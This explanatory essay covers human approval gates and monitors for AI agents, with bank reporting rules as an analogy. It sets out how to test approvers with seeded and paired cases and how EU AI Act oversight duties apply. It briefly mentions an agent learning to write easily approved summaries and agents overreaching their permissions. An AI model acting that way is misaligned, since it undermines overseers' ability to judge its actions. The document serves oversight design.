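Nobody seems to know how much crime this prevents. Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million of the $10,000 reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them in the Treasury's main search system. That percentage doesn't measure how useful the reports are, because some opened reports might be useless and even unopened ones might deter criminals. According to MeriTalk, GAO has also found that agencies usually don't track whether banks' reports of suspicious transactions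 were useful, so banks get little feedback.

Part of the problem is that the threshold dates from 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO estimates that adjusting it would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year. Some banks also find the rules for adding up transactions unclear, and some investigators say that large combined reports about unrelated people don't help them.

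There is no good count of how many innocent people the system flags, but an audit of one enforcement programme found that the IRS had mainly pursued people whose income was legal. The audit is *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* puts the share at 91% of 278 investigations in which auditors could determine the source of the money. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that in 231 cases, or 83%, there was no sign of a tax violation either. The IRS had seized $17.3 million in those cases.

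Some of these people may still have broken the law, because splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime. But the law exists to uncover other crimes, and most of these cases apparently involved none. In October 2014, the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in unusual circumstances, though the audit found that it still handled some cases improperly after that.

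The $10,000 threshold may soon change. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reports that members of Congress want to raise it. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering an increase and may also take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

The banks' experience suggests that an approval gate should add up related requests automatically but treat a split only as a reason to ask a question. Agents often divide large uploads into batches for technical reasons, so splitting is even weaker evidence of a bad purpose than it is with cash. The company should also record what each review found, because otherwise it will, like the banks, file reports without learning which ones matter.

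### Accounts, privacy and false alarms

Joint review works only if the reviewer can tell which requests belong together. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment cards, devices or internet addresses, which are harder to change than a username. These links can be wrong. Everyone in an office may share an internet address, for example, and a reviewer who combined their requests could mistake several people's unrelated work for one person's suspicious activity.

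No provider can see the parts of a task that went to a competitor's model or to one on the user's own computer. Providers could share their records, but each would then learn much more about users' work. The owner of the data is often better placed to spot related requests. For example, a company that controls its customer table can count every export, whichever agent or provider the employee used.

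Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A year of someone's requests could reveal an illness or a search for a new job, even if no single request does. To limit what the record reveals, a company could keep running totals and discard the text of requests, or let reviewers open the details only after a trigger. It could also delete the record when a project closes, but that would help a thief who worked slowly across several projects.

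If harmful sequences are rare, even an accurate monitor will mostly flag harmless ones. A monitor that catches 96% of harmful sequences and flags 10% of harmless ones would be about as good as the best result in Pramod and colleagues' test. If 100 of 100,000 sequences are harmful, it would flag 96 of those and 9,990 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 105 would be correct, and at five minutes each, reviewing all the flags would take about 840 hours.

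The company can reduce this burden by monitoring only sequences where theft is more likely and more damaging. Perhaps 200 of the 100,000 sequences involve large exports from the customer table, and 20 of those are thefts. The same monitor would flag about 19 thefts and 18 honest sequences. A reviewer could check these in an afternoon, but the other 80 harmful sequences would get no joint review.

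## Testing a gate and deciding how far to rely on it

Published catch rates come from experiments with other approvers, screens and requests, so a company that relies on a gate needs seeded tests to find out what its own approvers catch.

### How to run a test

1. Name the danger the gate is meant to stop. "Misuse" is too vague to test. "An employee acting alone sends customer records to a competitor and gives a false reason" tells the tester what a case must contain and what counts as a catch. Overreach by the agent needs separate cases, because an approver may be good at spotting one danger and bad at spotting the other.
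2. Build seeded cases for that danger, and honest cases to go with them. Without honest cases, an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score. Somebody other than the gate's designer should write the cases, or they will contain only the tricks the designer already thought of.
3. Mix the cases with real requests, at realistic rates and times. Some should arrive late in the day, after a long run of routine requests, or while the person who knows the project is on holiday.
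4. Count the harmful requests that approvers refuse and the honest ones they wrongly refuse, and record the time each decision takes, including the requester's wait. An approver who asks a question hasn't decided yet, so the tester should count the final answer.
5. Repeat the test a few months later, when the approvers have settled in, because people tend to be careful with a new procedure.

Testing approvers at realistic rates is slow. If one upload in 1,000 is a theft, a company would have to process about 200,000 uploads to include 200 test thefts at that rate. A workable compromise is to test twice. A practice session in which half the requests are harmful shows whether approvers can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Test cases spread over several months, perhaps one in every 100 requests, show whether they can still do so when they expect nothing to be wrong. Both results will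 probably overstate how well approvers will do in real use, because people miss more harmful requests when those requests are rarer.

A test theft also needs a colleague to act as the requester. An approver who catches the theft may report that colleague, so the colleague should agree to take part beforehand, and someone on the security team should know which requests are tests.

The company should test again whenever it changes the approvers, the screen or the agent. Mitchell and colleagues describe how a new version of an agent could weaken a gate even if nobody has changed the gate itself. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success during training, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people will approve.

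Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking, between tests, whether approvers ask for more information when the stakes rise. If they don't, that is a useful warning sign, because an approver who never looks beyond the request can't discover a hidden purpose. Tracking this doesn't replace measuring the catch rate, since approvers can ask for documents and then not read them.

### Why obvious dangers test only attention

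Suppose that in a seeded case, the agent asks to delete the live customer database and all its backups. Almost no legitimate task requires this, so an approver who reads and understands the command will refuse it, whatever reason the agent gives. If an approver allows it, they either didn't read the command or didn't understand it. The experiment with 1,053 testers used clearly dangerous commands, so it mainly measured attention.

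Reading a request carefully doesn't reveal that its purpose is to steal the customer table, so in a test, a gate could stop every deletion and still miss every theft. Practice on obvious dangers might even teach approvers to expect harmful requests to look harmful.

Tests of attention are still worth running because they help explain other results. If approvers miss both the deletions and the thefts, they may be overloaded, and the company should start by reducing the number of requests. If they catch the deletions but miss the thefts, they are reading carefully but lack evidence, and reducing requests alone won't help.

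### Paired cases

To test how well approvers judge purpose, the company can use pairs of requests, one honest and one dishonest. Both requests in a pair have the same plan, stated reason and screen. Only the evidence outside the request differs.

For the customer table, both requests might ask to upload 100,000 records to the same account "for the supplier migration". In the honest case, the purchasing department has a signed contract and the supplier expects the file. In the dishonest case, neither purchasing nor the supplier has heard of the project. An approver who looks only at the screen will, on average, refuse both kinds equally often, so any difference in the refusal rates must come from outside evidence or chance.

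The tester has to prepare in advance the evidence that an approver would look for when checking. The purchasing department and whoever answers the supplier's phone need to know what to say. Otherwise an approver who checks properly will learn nothing, and the test will underrate the most careful approvers.

The two requests in a pair should go to different approvers, or to the same one months apart, in random order. The difference between the requests should also vary from pair to pair. If the missing contract always reveals the theft, approvers will learn to check for a contract and stop asking who owns the account.

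Some pairs should differ only in ways the approver couldn't discover. For example, the migration may be real in both cases, but in the dishonest one the employee plans to keep a second copy of the file. Nobody should blame the approvers for missing this. The company should record it as a danger the gate doesn't cover, and look for another safeguard.

If principals approve their own requests, paired cases are unnecessary, because the gate's catch rate for a dishonest principal is zero.

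### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company tests its gate with 200 pairs, which makes 400 requests:

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Honest requests | 190 | 10 |
| Dishonest requests | 184 | 16 |

The gate catches 8% of the dishonest requests and refuses 5% of the honest ones. Refusing 5% of all requests at random would catch 5% of the dishonest ones, so the approvers' judgement adds only 3 percentage points.

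The likelihood ratio measures how much an approval or refusal changes the odds that a request is dishonest. Approvers say yes to 92% of dishonest requests and 95% of honest ones, so the ratio for an approval is 0.92 / 0.95, or about 0.97. If one request in 1,000 is dishonest, about 0.97 in 1,000 approved requests will be. The ratio for a refusal is 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6, so even among refused requests, fewer than two in 1,000 are dishonest.

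The 3-point difference could also be due to chance. Suppose the gate approved both requests in 176 pairs and refused both in two. These 178 pairs don't show whether it can tell honest requests from dishonest ones. In the remaining 22 pairs, it refused only the dishonest request 14 times and only the honest one eight times. A fair coin tossed 22 times would give a split at least this uneven about 29% of the time.

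With this much disagreement within pairs, the company would need roughly 950 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point difference. That would be a poor use of its time, because a gate that catches 8% of thefts is weak whether or not the difference is real.

The company would do better to change the gate and run the test again. Suppose approvers now have to call the supplier, and they refuse 120 of the 200 dishonest requests and 12 of the honest ones. The catch rate is then 60%, and an approval multiplies the odds of theft by 0.40 / 0.94, or about 0.43. If each call takes ten minutes, the company spends about 280 hours for every theft it stops, which is well worth it if a stolen table costs $1 million.

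### When a test finds no misses

A perfect score can also be misleading. If approvers catch all 60 dangerous commands in a test, their true miss rate could still be about 5%, because approvers who miss 5% of such commands have about a 5% chance of catching 60 in a row.

As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no misses, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than three divided by the number of cases. To show that the rate is below about 1%, the company needs 300 cases without a miss.

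This rule assumes the cases are independent and typical of the danger. Sixty versions of the same command are closer to one case than to 60, and a test of the company's best approver doesn't measure the others. A thief will also look for a method the test left out. The measured rate covers only the kinds of theft the tester imagined, so it doesn't estimate the chance of stopping a thief who knows how the gate works.

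### Stating the result in a safety argument

A safety argument sets out why a system is safe enough for a particular use and includes evidence for each claim. Zhu and Cai recommend attaching evidence to a specific claim instead of giving a whole system a permanent score. They also warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective, and the same applies to an approve button.

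"A human approves every upload" is therefore not enough. The argument should name the danger, the approver, the measured rate and what remains if the gate fails. With the first result from the worked example, it could look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Danger | An employee acting alone sends the customer table to a competitor and gives a false reason |
| Approver | A colleague on the same team, whom the software picks at random |
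| Measured rate | Refused 16 of 200 test thefts (8%, plausibly 5% to 13%) and 10 of 200 honest requests, with the current agent and screen |
| What remains if the gate fails | The software allows uploads only to addresses in signed contracts, and invented customers in each file would reveal a leak |

This statement shows that the gate does little to prevent theft and that most of the protection comes from the fixed addresses. The company therefore couldn't cite the approver to justify letting the agent upload files to any address. Zhu and Cai propose widening an agent's authority only where evidence supports it, including evidence that someone will detect failures and can recover from them.

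Several weak safeguards may be strong together, but multiplying their miss rates can overstate their combined strength. If the gate misses 92% of thefts and a monitor of total exports misses 30%, multiplying gives 28% that get past both. This is correct only if the two fail independently. A patient thief with a plausible story may get past both for the same reason, so the company should send the same test thefts through both safeguards and count how many get past both.

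### When a gate exists to place blame

An organisation that has never tested its gate may still find it useful, because the person who approved the action can be blamed when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people can blame a human operator for a failure the operator had little control over. Elish compares the operator, who protects the technology by taking the blame, to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

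One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level in the relevant tank directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about the clogging pipe that led to the initial fault and had kept the reactor running. The operators made the accident worse, but they were acting on the information that others had chosen to give them.

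An approver can end up in the same position if the screen doesn't show who owns the account that will receive a file. Some signs suggest that a gate exists mainly to place blame:

- The approver has to confirm that a request is "for a legitimate purpose" but has no way to check.
- The workload leaves a few seconds for each decision.
- The log records who approved a request but not what the screen showed them.
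- Approvers face questions when they refuse, and punishment when an approved request turns out badly.
- Nobody knows what share of harmful requests the gate catches.
- After an incident, the company disciplines the approver and leaves the gate as it was.

An approver who had the facts, the time and the authority to refuse, but approved without looking, bears some responsibility. A log that preserves the screen the approver saw helps distinguish that person from one who had no real chance to review the request or refuse it.

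Laws can create the same problem on a larger scale. Green (2022) examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that people are largely unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies then make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. Governments gain a false sense of security, while the blame for harm shifts to the people who operate the systems. Green adds that even ideal oversight can lend legitimacy to an unjust use. For example, careful approvers could check every step of a surveillance programme whose aim is unjust.

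### The case for oversight rules

Green proposes that a government agency should have to show that its planned oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and monitor the results afterwards. This would put the burden of proof on the agency rather than on the person who later has to supervise the system. Green does not conclude that governments should simply remove the human.

Another reason to require oversight is that developers can't list every sequence of actions an agent might take, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. No test before release can cover them all, so somebody has to judge the agent's actions while it works. People can do this with some success, and in Yan's experiment, participants who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the assistant's overreach.

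A legal duty can also strengthen an approver's position. An employee who delays a profitable project can then cite the law instead of relying only on their own judgement, and the company may have to give them a working stop button and time for training.

These arguments are convincing for mistakes and overreach but much weaker when a principal hides their purpose. In that case, a rule that only requires a person's approval may do nothing more than make that person responsible for the outcome. A better rule would require the organisation to measure what its approvers catch.

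### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known legal duty of this kind. It requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help to select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out.

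The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that already fall under EU safety law.

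### How to test compliance

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight but does not specify how to measure it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to check, for example, whether a stop button exists and whether anyone has told the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers could observe overseers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and intervene correctly.

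Checklists take little time or expertise, but the gate in the worked example could pass one while missing 92% of thefts. Experiments provide empirical evidence, but they need time and specialists, and their results may not carry over to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. For approval gates, a checklist seems more useful for rejecting hopeless designs, such as one in which the approver has no power to refuse. A gate that passes should still be tested, because even a clear pass is weak evidence of what approvers catch.

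Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft European standard that Germany's standards body published in August for public comment until 7 October. It has sections on testing for automation bias, on overload, and on reviewing who does the overseeing. If the European Commission formally recognises the final version, the law will presume that systems which follow it meet the requirements it covers.

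Non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends a "forced error" mode that makes a system produce some wrong outputs as a test. In one example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice the error and enter the correct dose. In another, a system suggests an amount of public aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs.

AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. This caution makes sense for an insulin pump. But people in a test environment may know they are being tested, in which case the results won't show how carefully they normally work. For an approval gate, software can block a seeded request even after someone approves it, which makes live tests much safer. If the company can't guarantee that block, it should test only in a test environment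 and treat the result as optimistic.

Both of AESIA's examples contain an error that an attentive expert could find in the case itself. To test how well an overseer judges purpose, an agency could use two identical aid applications, one from a real family and one from a family an official invented to collect the money. The overseer would have to consult a population register to tell them apart.

### Whether the duties reach the user's purpose

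Article 14 of the EU AI Act says human oversight should reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when a system is used for its intended purpose or subject to "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider designed the system, not a person's reason for using it on a particular occasion.

Because the duty extends to misuse, a provider that can foresee officials using its system to pay invented families should consider that risk, and could respond by requiring a second official's approval. But the abilities listed in Article 14 all concern the system: understanding it, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. The list does not include finding out why somebody wants the output.

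Many gates also fall outside Article 14. An agent that uploads files for a sales team would probably not count as high-risk, so the article would not apply to its gate, even though the upload could expose 100,000 people's data.

The article's strictest rule has the same limit. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance from their faces on camera, the deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two reviewers confirm that the system has found the right person, which they can do without knowing why the organisation is looking for that person.
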